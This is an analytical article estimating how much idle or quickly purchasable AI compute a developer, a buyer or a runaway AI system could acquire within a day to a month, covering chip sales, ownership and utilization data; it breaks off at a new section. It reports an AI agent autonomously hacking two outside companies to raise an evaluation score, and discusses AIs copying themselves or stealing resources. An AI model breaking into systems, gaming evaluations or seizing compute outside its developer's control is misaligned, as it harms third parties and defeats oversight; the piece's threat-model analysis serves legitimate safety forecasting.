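# How much idle or quickly purchasable compute a fast-scaling AI system could acquire

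## Fix the actor, the time limit and the unit of compute

Acquirable compute is the computing power that a particular actor could have running within a particular time, beyond what it already uses. It matters to the long-running debate over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could improve once AI systems do much of the research. In a software-only takeoff, AI improves AI software, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress becomes very fast with little or no growth in hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the main reason to expect such speed, which is that new software can raise performance on existing machines, so nobody has to wait for factories to make more chips.

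An AI system that suddenly became much better could be short of machines to run on. We can roughly estimate how many more it could get in a day or a month from idle data centers, rental companies or other people's computers.

### What the chips are for

An AI chip is a processor built for machine learning, such as an Nvidia data center GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Its strength is doing very many calculations in parallel (*AI Sovereignty*, 2026). Nvidia's DGX H100, a common AI server, holds eight of these chips. Developers use them for training and inference. Training is the long, intensive computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or, in the takeoff scenario, to do AI research.

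Training a large model usually takes far more chips than running one copy of it. A commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 post *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that about 10,000 GPUs had trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and that about eight could run a copy. If so, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The guess is rough, and the gap is smaller for models that get better answers by computing longer on each request. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that the more inference compute each copy needs, the fewer copies a given stock of chips can run at once.

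Better software does not always relieve a shortage of hardware, and in early 2026 it seems to have made one worse. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman attributed the shortage to agents, programs that work for minutes or hours on a single instruction. Newman wrote that installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but demand was growing faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of takeoff, models physical compute as a ceiling on the capabilities that anyone can deploy.

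### Where "hardware overhang" comes from

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument by several prominent AI researchers. They expected hardware to soon offer the processing power of a human brain at a low price, and the software for human-level AI to follow within two decades, so they concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

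*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's blog post about their conference talk, argues that the amount of spare hardware available when the first human-level AI works depends on whether hardware or software was the obstacle. If hardware was the obstacle, researchers will have built the first system close to the limit of what they can afford. Little computing power will remain for extra copies, and hardware growth will set the pace of what follows. If software was the obstacle, hardware will have kept improving for years after it was sufficient, so many copies, or very fast ones, can start immediately. Sandberg was already calling this surplus a "hardware overhang". An early takeoff would therefore be fairly gradual and a late one sharp.

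Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wider public in 2014. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined AIs copying themselves across a large, cheap hardware base until they outnumbered people. Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, reports a simpler version from Bostrom's book, in which a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later summary in the series, Bostrom worried that a bigger overhang would leave less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach.

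The reading group also raised an objection that still applies. If hardware is cheap and useful, the project should already be using a lot of it. One participant replied that a human-level system could earn money or steal resources for its makers, but conceded that this fits a small private team better than a government-funded project.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) then defined the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. If the owners turn that hardware over to AI, one powerful system is soon followed by many. If suitable hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

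Other writers define compute overhang differently. For *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman asked friends what the phrase meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, and preferred to say there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts uses the term the same way in its post on the cruxes, about what would happen if a policy held training down for some years and then lapsed. The wiki entry *Computing overhang* attributes the overhang to algorithms that make poor use of existing computers. Newman also counts chip factories and digitized text as resources that were available before there was a use for them.

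People who argue about pausing AI use "hardware overhang" differently, to mean a backlog of chips that builds up while development waits. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that racing ahead is a safe way to avoid such a backlog. One reason it gives is a general version of the point about GPT-4, that if training needs the most computing power, finishing training frees a large amount of hardware to run copies of the AI.

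The 2018 sense of "overhang" is the right one for estimating acquirable compute, because it refers to existing machines that could run the system, and these can be counted. But, as Stein-Perlman observed, forecasts should depend on how much hardware a lab could use if it wanted to, not on the global supply. Even when the overhang is very large, a single actor with a deadline may be able to acquire only a small part of it.

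### The unit: H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chip shipments. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for inference and, at the major labs, for training.

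A chip count is converted to H100e by multiplying it by the chip's speed relative to an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s are 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,299 trillion operations per second for Amazon's Trainium2 and 1,979 trillion for the H100, a ratio of 0.66. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025 therefore come to about 460,000 H100e, close to the 470,000 that Epoch AI lists. Based on the figures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming GPUs match 33 H100s.

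H100e measures theoretical peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so a gaming GPU rated at a third of an H100 may be much less than a third as useful for running a large model. Because H100e is a rate, it also leaves out how long the chips run. Ten thousand H100e is the same capacity whether it runs for a day or a month, though it does thirty times as much work in a month.

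### Three actors and three deadlines

The answer depends heavily on who is acquiring the compute. The first case is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, running its own fast-improving system. It already has a large fleet of chips. Only the chips running that system count as "already in use", so those that serve customers or train other models are acquirable if the developer can reassign them. The reading group's objection applies to compute beyond the developer's own fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Ten times that would have been 17 million, when the chips sold worldwide came to roughly 20 million.

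The second actor is a lawful buyer with money but no fleet of its own. This buyer may find it easy to increase its compute tenfold because it starts with so little, and its limit is what sellers have on offer that week.

The third is an AI system acting outside its developer's control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. The episode is evidence that a system can break into other people's computers unprompted. It provides little evidence of how much computing power a system could keep, because the agent was not seeking chips.

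For this third actor, it matters where the model runs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such a system, distinguishes an agent that runs its own model weights and needs its own chips from one that calls a model on a provider's servers and can work from a consumer laptop. The laptop adds almost nothing to the total. The chips that run the model belong to the provider, which can cut the agent off, and are already counted in the provider's fleet.

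The time limits should be a day, a week and a month. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" lasts minutes to days and his "moderate" one months or years, so a day falls within the first range and a month is at the edge of the second. The clock should start when the actor sets out to get the chips and stop when they are doing useful work, not when a contract is signed or the chips arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months from delivery to earning money, and Epoch AI noted that this was down to weeks by late 2025. Chips that have already been delivered may therefore just be working within a month. Chips for an unbuilt data center will not be, and in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects the wait to lengthen as projects get bigger.

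### The formula, and the chip with two names on it

With those choices made, the estimate is a sum over sources of compute:

**acquirable compute = Σ (capacity × share free × share reachable in time × usable fraction)**

Capacity is measured in H100e. The share free is the fraction of that capacity that is idle or that its controller would release from other work. The share reachable in time is the fraction of the free capacity that the actor can have running by the deadline. The usable fraction is how much of the reachable capacity remains usable given the limits of memory, network and interruption. Because each factor applies only to what remains after the previous one, if half of the free chips in a data center are reachable within a week, the share reachable in time is 0.5, even though those chips may be only a twentieth of all the chips there.

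In a hypothetical data center of 300,000 H100e, 10% of the capacity is free, a buyer can reach half of that in a week, and 60% of what the buyer can reach is usable. The buyer gets 300,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9,000 H100e, which is only 3% of the total capacity, even though none of the three fractions looks severe on its own.

The uncertainties multiply as well. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales mostly reach about 1.5 times in either direction from the median, which is narrow for this subject. If each of the other three factors is known only to within a factor of two either way, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.5 either way, so even one significant figure overstates its precision. If the errors all lean in the same direction, as they will when the same optimistic assumption lies behind each estimate, the product could be off by a factor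 of 12.

The most common error is to count the same chips under both their owner and their tenant, since most chips that matter have both. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Under the invented fractions above, 9,000 of those H100e would be acquirable. A list of data center owners would include them under xAI and a list of AI developers would include them under Anthropic, so adding the two lists would give 18,000. This error is not limited to unusual deals, because cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, as Epoch AI points out. The two companies together probably used at least 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, all of which could be counted twice.

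Each chip should be counted once, under whoever decides what it does next. A rented chip counts toward its tenant's total, and the owner's total includes only the chips it uses itself or has not rented out. This rule also settles most of the ambiguous cases. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on capacity that may equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI cannot reassign those machines to research, so they count toward Microsoft's total. The totals for the three actors should not be added together, because the actors would be competing for many of the same chips.

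## Count the AI chips in operation and who holds them

The world's stock of AI chips limits how much compute anyone could acquire. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running in data centers. The stock has probably more than doubled since then.

### Inferring sales from revenue

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates the number for most companies by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and its comments to investors show roughly how that revenue splits among chip models. Prices come from news reports and analysts.

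At $25,000 a chip, $10 billion of revenue means 400,000 H100s, or 400,000 H100e. The same revenue from B200s, which are part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and cost about $37,000 each, means about 270,000 chips. Each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so those chips come to about 680,000 H100e. Assigning revenue to the wrong generation therefore makes the compute estimate badly wrong, even if the revenue figure is exact.

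One good check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. In H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's, which is close for a method that relies on press reports of prices.

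Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google does not disclose its TPU numbers, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which sells Google the TPUs, and a price estimated from manufacturing costs and an assumed profit margin of about 60%. Amazon has said that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early February 2026. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

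Epoch AI's 90% intervals typically span a factor of two, but the width varies by chip. In the quarterly table behind Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the range for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 is 461,000 to 638,000 chips, a factor of 1.4. The range for Google's TPUv7, which was just entering production, is 24,000 to 78,000, a factor of more than three. The world total should have a smaller percentage uncertainty than a single row because some errors cancel, but an error in the assumed price of an Nvidia chip would affect many rows at once.

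Epoch AI's revisions also show how uncertain its estimates are. In January 2026 it put Trainium2 sales at about 2.5 million chips and was "relatively confident" that they exceeded 2 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million came out about a week later, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction. The difference of 1.1 million chips amounted to about 720,000 H100e, less than 4% of the world total, so a large error about one chip changed the total little. The changelog also records a 36% increase in the estimated computing power of all TPUs, mostly because Google had probably moved to newer models sooner than assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

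### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI counts dedicated AI chips for data centers. Its count excludes gaming GPUs, ordinary processors and the chips in self-driving cars, so any estimate that includes consumer devices has to add them separately. It also excludes chips from smaller makers, such as Intel and Cerebras, and chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks these companies' chips together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

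Epoch AI never subtracts retired chips, however, which makes its total too high. In the quarterly table, all the Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all of them had been retired, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

### Chips bought but not yet running

A chip may not be in operation until months after it is sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler still has to build and ship the servers, and the data center has to install them. In its model of OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI assumes the whole process takes between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

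The length of the lag matters a lot because sales are growing fast. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. So at the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100e had been paid for but not yet switched on.

To bring these figures up to late 2026, two growth rates are useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Starting from 12 million H100e in mid-2025, that gives

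12 million × 2.6 ≈ 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026.

The second rate is for new sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, raising the total from 16 to 20 million. At 26% growth, the next two quarters would add 5.0 and 6.3 million, again bringing the total to about 31 million. The two estimates share most of their data, so their agreement shows little more than that the arithmetic is consistent. Another two quarters at the same rate would add 7.9 and 10 million, for a total of about 49 million H100e by the end of 2026.

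| Date | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 16 million | 12 million |
| Mid-2026 (extrapolated) | 31 million | 25 million | 20 million |
| End of 2026 (extrapolated) | 49 million | 39 million | 31 million |

The growth could have slowed in the second half of the year. Epoch AI sees some signs of deceleration, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed to its revenue by July. Broadcom's business points to continued growth. It shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, and Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that the company expected its AI revenue, which includes networking equipment, to rise from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion in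 one quarter. Even if worldwide sales had stayed at 6.3 million H100e a quarter, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 44 million.

The assumed lag therefore matters more than the assumed growth. If an actor could acquire 1% of the world's stock within a day, it would get 490,000 H100e based on all chips sold by the end of 2026, but about 310,000 based on only the chips running by then, assuming a two-quarter lag. The first figure is nearly 60% higher because it includes chips that nobody could use that day.

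The estimate should count uninstalled chips separately. They add nothing within a day. Within a month, they add roughly what was due to go live anyway, unless the owner can speed up the work. At the growth rates above, that is 2.5 to 3 million H100e a month worldwide around the end of 2026. This figure is not very sensitive to the lag. A longer lag means more chips waiting, but those going live come from an earlier, smaller month of sales. Nearly all of these chips presumably have a user waiting, so mainly the company that ordered them could acquire them. The total excludes chips that Nvidia and others have made but not yet sold.

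Totals from different dates are also easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, before sales data for the last quarter of 2025 were complete. At current growth rates, a year-old total is too low by a factor of about 2.5.

### Who owns the chips

Most AI chips in operation belong to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of clouds and data centers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's share is in its own TPUs, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

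Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers, the hyperscalers, bring in about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that half among companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. The combined share is more certain than the individual ones because Nvidia's statements cover only the total. The hyperscalers hold a larger share of all AI chips than of Nvidia's because Google and Amazon also keep the chips they design.

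Ownership is a poor guide to location because American companies build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The ownership data have a separate category for Chinese companies, but that category leaves out smuggled chips, which should still be in the world total under some other owner.

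### Who uses them

Frontier developers are not, for the most part, the ones that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five developers with the most compute in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
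| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all chips sold, but the estimates mostly cover chips already running, because they start where possible from the electrical power of working data centers. The five's share of running chips is 38% if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half. That seems right unless installation usually takes close to two quarters. If it takes one quarter, the five would reach half only if their combined compute were about 30% higher than estimated.

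A company can own far more or far fewer chips than its AI lab uses. The ownership data count rented chips, including nearly all of those used by OpenAI and Anthropic, as belonging to the cloud company. Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly three times DeepMind's share, and says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Even the big owners rent from others. Meta has leased capacity from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and re-rents them to customers.

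Together, the two sets of figures give an estimate of how much compute the hyperscalers own beyond what the leading developers use. If 16 million H100e was running and hyperscalers owned 71% of it, they had about 11.4 million. The five developers used 6.1 million, but SpaceXAI mostly used its own chips, so at most about 5.5 million came from hyperscalers. That leaves at least 5.9 million H100e that hyperscalers owned and used for other purposes, such as serving other cloud customers, advertising systems or Microsoft's own service for running OpenAI's models. A developer that wanted to expand quickly would have to get much of its extra compute from this pool, which the five hyperscalers control.

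The split by user has probably changed since then. In May, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026. If they did, their combined compute would grow from 2.9 million H100e to about 11.7 million by the end of the year, and their share of the running stock would rise from 18% to about 30%, assuming a one-quarter lag. The compute running outside the two companies would still double, from about 13 million H100e to about 28 million.

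## Measure how much of that capacity is idle

About 39 million H100e may be running at the end of 2026, if chips take a quarter to install. Published figures for the idle share of a fleet range from 1% to 95%. Much of that spread comes from people defining "idle" differently.

### Four meanings of "idle"

A chip may be unreserved, in which case an outsider could use it if the owner offers it for rent. A chip may also be reserved but inactive because its tenant is saving it for later or has forgotten about it. Only the tenant, or an operator with authority over the tenant's jobs, can start using it again. Other chips have a program loaded but are waiting for data from a disk, a network or another processor. The program still occupies memory, so these chips need better software rather than another user. Finally, a busy chip may perform far fewer operations per second than its peak, and only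 better software can change that.

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar breakdown that Google's engineers use for the company's TPUs. It multiplies three fractions: how often a program has all the chips it needs, how often it makes progress once it has them, and how close that progress comes to the hardware's limit.

Applying fractions from real fleets to a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 H100e shows how much the choice of measure matters. Boston University (2026) reports that researchers reserved 60% of the GPU capacity at its computing and data science faculty from July to September 2026. At that rate, 400 of the 1,000 H100e would be unreserved.

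*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the activity of 756 GPUs in an academic cluster, recorded every second for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the reserved time. For another 15%, a program was loaded but the GPUs were almost inactive, often just after a data transfer. They were active for the remaining 61%, which would be 366 of the other 600 H100e in the example.

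The last fraction comes from The Information, which quoted a researcher at an xAI rival as saying that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40% of peak arithmetic. At 40%, the 366 active H100e do the work of 146 running at peak.

| Where the capacity goes | H100e | Who could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreserved | 400 | An outsider, if the owner offers it |
| Reserved, no program loaded | 144 | The tenant or the operator |
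| Program loaded but waiting | 90 | Nobody without better software |
| Active but below peak | 220 | Nobody without better software |
| Arithmetic performed | 146 | |

The cluster's utilization is therefore 60% measured by reserved chips, 46% by chips with a program loaded, 37% by active chips, and 15% by arithmetic done as a share of the peak. Boston University's own count of active use was 32% of total capacity, or 54% of reserved GPU-hours, which is close to the example's 37% of total capacity.

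Estimates of acquirable compute should ignore the gap between chips' actual and peak arithmetic rates. H100e is a peak measure, and any new task will also run below peak. An AI system could narrow the gap by writing more efficient programs, but a software-only takeoff already assumes that software progress, so counting it as extra hardware would count it twice.

The Information reported in 2026 that xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs were achieving about 11% of their peak arithmetic. Someone who mistook this for the share of GPUs in use would conclude that about 445,000 were idle. Some probably were, since training tends to come in bursts, with pauses while researchers study the results. But the figure could also be 11% if every GPU were running an inefficient program.

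### Cast AI's 5%

The lowest GPU utilization figure in recent circulation is an average of 5%, from Cast AI (2026). The company sells software that automates clusters managed with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* gives the sample as 23,000 clusters.

These clusters ran on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cast AI measured them directly, from the start of 2025 to April 2026, before their operators turned on its automation. Direct measurement is more reliable than a survey, but the sample includes only organizations that later used a product for cutting cloud waste, and many of them presumably had waste to cut. Cast AI also has a commercial interest in reporting high waste. If it averaged over clusters instead of chips, a cluster with two GPUs would count as much as one with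 two thousand.

The 5% measures activity only on GPUs that customers were already paying for, so it can't be used to estimate how many were unreserved. Cast AI thinks companies buy enough GPUs for their busiest hours and hoard them because they fear they won't get them back. TechNewsWorld quotes Debo Ray, the founder of another infrastructure company, describing clusters with 96 GPUs that ran at 23% utilization, where 31 copies of a program sat idle for 22 hours a day.

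Some of Cast AI's sample did much better. One organization reached 30% utilization on its H100s and 49% on its H200s, and Cast AI shows a cluster of 136 H200s holding steady at 49%.

Applying the 5% to the whole world gives an absurd result. Of the 16 million H100e in service at the end of 2025, only 800,000 would have been active. The five largest AI developers had 6.1 million. If those had been active just 30% of the time, like the H100s in Cast AI's better example, an average of 1.8 million would have been active, more than twice the total implied for the whole world.

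Average utilization depends mostly on who holds the chips. Suppose companies like those in the sample hold a tenth of the world's AI chips and use them 5% of the time, while everyone else uses theirs 50% of the time. The world average is then 45.5%, and it would fall only to 45% if those companies stopped using their chips.

### What other fleets report

Nvidia found far less waste in its own research clusters. Waste from jobs that held GPUs without using them was about 5.5%, and engineers cut it to about 1%, partly with a program that ends inactive jobs and frees their GPUs. Nvidia says healthy GPUs there are infrequently left without a job, but jobs frequently use their GPUs inefficiently. It counts a job as idle only after a full hour without GPU activity, so these percentages would exclude a job that did nothing for 50 minutes of every hour.

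A similarly low figure comes from Perlmutter, a supercomputer with 6,144 GPUs at the US research center NERSC. In *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads*, Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) examined 118,276 jobs from July 2024 and found that those that never used their GPUs took up only 3% of the machine time. They also report an average GPU utilization of 72%, but this is the average of each job's highest reading, so a job that hits 100% for ten seconds and then does nothing for an hour counts as 100%. The average over time must be lower, and the data cover only machines with a job on them.

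A GPU can be mostly idle over the length of the job that reserved it. In the cluster studied in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), half of the single-GPU jobs kept the GPU's processing cores less than 5% busy on average, and only 10% kept them more than 50% busy. Even among jobs longer than eight hours, only a third exceeded 50%.

The best public evidence on a large commercial fleet is from Alibaba. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, released six months of records for 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 Alibaba departments. High-priority jobs reserved 68% of the capacity. Alibaba then let cheaper, interruptible jobs use the rest, and the reserved share rose to 93%.

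Not all of the remaining 7% is usable. Some idle GPUs are on servers where other jobs occupy the rest of the machine, or where no CPUs are free to feed them data. Depending on how much a job needs, this rules out between 5% and 28% of the idle GPUs. Large jobs also need chips that are close together on the network. Alibaba's cluster had room for 15 jobs of 256 H20 GPUs each if the chips could be anywhere in the cluster, but only four if each job's chips had to share a network switch.

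The same fleet was almost fully reserved but looked nearly idle. Alibaba's GPUs for online inference, which answers users' requests as they arrive, had a median core utilization of 6%. For generative AI models the median was 5%, about the same as Cast AI's average, but those models filled 94% of the GPUs' memory, so another user could not simply load a second large model onto those chips. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Meiyi Li (2026) estimated the fleet's electricity use from the same records and attributed only 1.6% of the computing equipment's power to unreserved GPUs. Li concluded that low utilization did not mean an equally large pool of switched-off hardware.

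Power draw is an imperfect measure of idleness. In the study by Lei and colleagues, one idle L40S GPU drew around 110 watts with a program loaded and about 35 watts after the program ended. Activity readings are imperfect too. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) computes eight different utilization figures for each case it tests, and warns that a GPU can look busy while doing little useful work.

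Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that 52.7% of execution records in the Alibaba data were for jobs that had a place on a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. This is a share of records, not of GPU time, so a launch that fails within a minute counts as much as a service that runs for a month. The figure therefore does not mean that half the fleet was available. Zhang and Liao also cite a review that puts typical GPU utilization at 25% to 50% in production clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft, SenseTime and elsewhere. That range is probably a better guide to activity in large fleets than 5%, but most of the inactive time still belongs to someone.

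### When the spare capacity appears

An idle share is an average over time, so an actor with a one-day deadline also needs to know when the chips are free and for how long.

Demand for online inference rises and falls with its users' waking hours. An operator with just enough chips for the busiest hour will have some to spare at night, and the average amount is easy to calculate:

**average spare share = 1 − (average load ÷ peak load)**

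The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its server usage for one day in February 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. On average, therefore, 18% of the peak capacity was spare (1 − 226.75/278), which is about 51 servers or 410 GPUs.

More of the fleet is free in the middle of the night than on average. If demand falls as far below its average as it rises above it, the minimum is about 175 servers, which leaves 37% of the fleet free for a short time. At the daily peak, nothing is free. A task that can stop every morning and resume every evening could therefore use 18% of the fleet on average, but a task that has to run continuously could use none.

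The formula applies only when the peak load fills the whole fleet. If the operator keeps a reserve for surges or breakdowns, the peak load in the formula should be replaced with the total number of servers. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google deliberately leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

But operators often use spare inference capacity for other work. DeepSeek moved its spare servers to research and training at night. Alibaba pays rebates to departments that hand back reserved GPUs when they don't need them. Departments return up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, equivalent to about 6% of the fleet for an hour, and lower-priority jobs use 90% of the returned time on average. Counting the whole difference between day and night inference use as idle would therefore include chips that are already running other jobs. Stopping those jobs would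 free the chips, but that is a separate source of compute.

Rarely used services have a more irregular pattern. *ModelLess* (2026), which proposes a way for such services to share GPUs, replays a week of their requests and releases a service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. This frees 48% of the GPU time. Half of the idle spells last about a minute or less, but spells of more than an hour contain 59% of the idle time. Multiplying 48% by 59% puts 28% of all GPU time in these longer spells. That would be enough for many small tasks, provided they could give up a GPU quickly, since the owner wants each one back about 99 times a day.

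### Idle shares by class of owner

In the table below, a chip is idle if nobody has reserved it or if its tenant has nothing running on it. Chips that are waiting for data or running below peak arithmetic speed don't count as idle, nor does capacity the owner could free only by stopping other work. Rented chips count under their tenant, as before. The percentages are rough judgments, because each class is much larger than the few fleets with published data.

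| Who controls the chips | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Hyperscalers and other cloud companies | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Universities and public supercomputers | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| Other companies | 25% | 50% | 90% |

For frontier developers, the low value is Nvidia's result after its clean-up, the middle value is its result before the clean-up, and the high value is roughly what DeepSeek would have had if it had left its spare servers empty at night. The low end deserves some weight because these companies are short of compute, as Anthropic's customers found in the spring of 2026. However, none of the fleets above is a cluster where a leading American developer trains its largest models, and a single company can be far outside the range. Tom's Hardware cites reports that xAI's Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than users of its chatbot,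 Grok, needed. That data center had nearly half as much compute as xAI's lab was using at the end of 2025, but the deal with Anthropic soon made it unavailable.

The range for cloud companies relies heavily on data from Alibaba, where 7% of GPUs were unreserved. Adding a few percent for reserved GPUs with nothing running gives a middle value of about 10%. The high value is close to the 32% that Alibaba would have left unreserved without its interruptible jobs. A cloud company with a long queue of customers could have less than 5% of its GPUs idle, and one that has just opened a data center could have well over 30% idle for a few weeks.

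Universities vary more. The low value is based on Perlmutter's 3%, with a small allowance for machines between jobs. The high value of 54% assumes that 40% of capacity is unreserved, as at Boston University, and that the rest is inactive 24% of the time, the rate Lei and colleagues measured for reserved time. The middle value uses the same 24% and adds a little for unreserved chips.

The idle shares for other companies are the highest and rest on the weakest evidence. The low value fits a cluster like Cast AI's best, which had 49% utilization, if its GPUs were waiting for about half of their inactive time and truly idle for the rest. The middle value follows *ModelLess*. The high value assumes that nearly all of the inactivity Cast AI recorded came from GPUs with nothing running.

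The amount of idle compute depends on the size of the pool as well as the idle share. Boston University's reserved hours imply a pool of about 37 GPUs, so an idle share of 54% is about 20 GPUs. At the end of 2025, 5% of the five largest developers' compute was about 300,000 H100e.

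## Work out what an AI developer could move from other uses

A frontier developer can first look for more chips in its own fleet, where many are serving customers, training other models or running unrelated experiments.

### Bring the fleet sizes up to date

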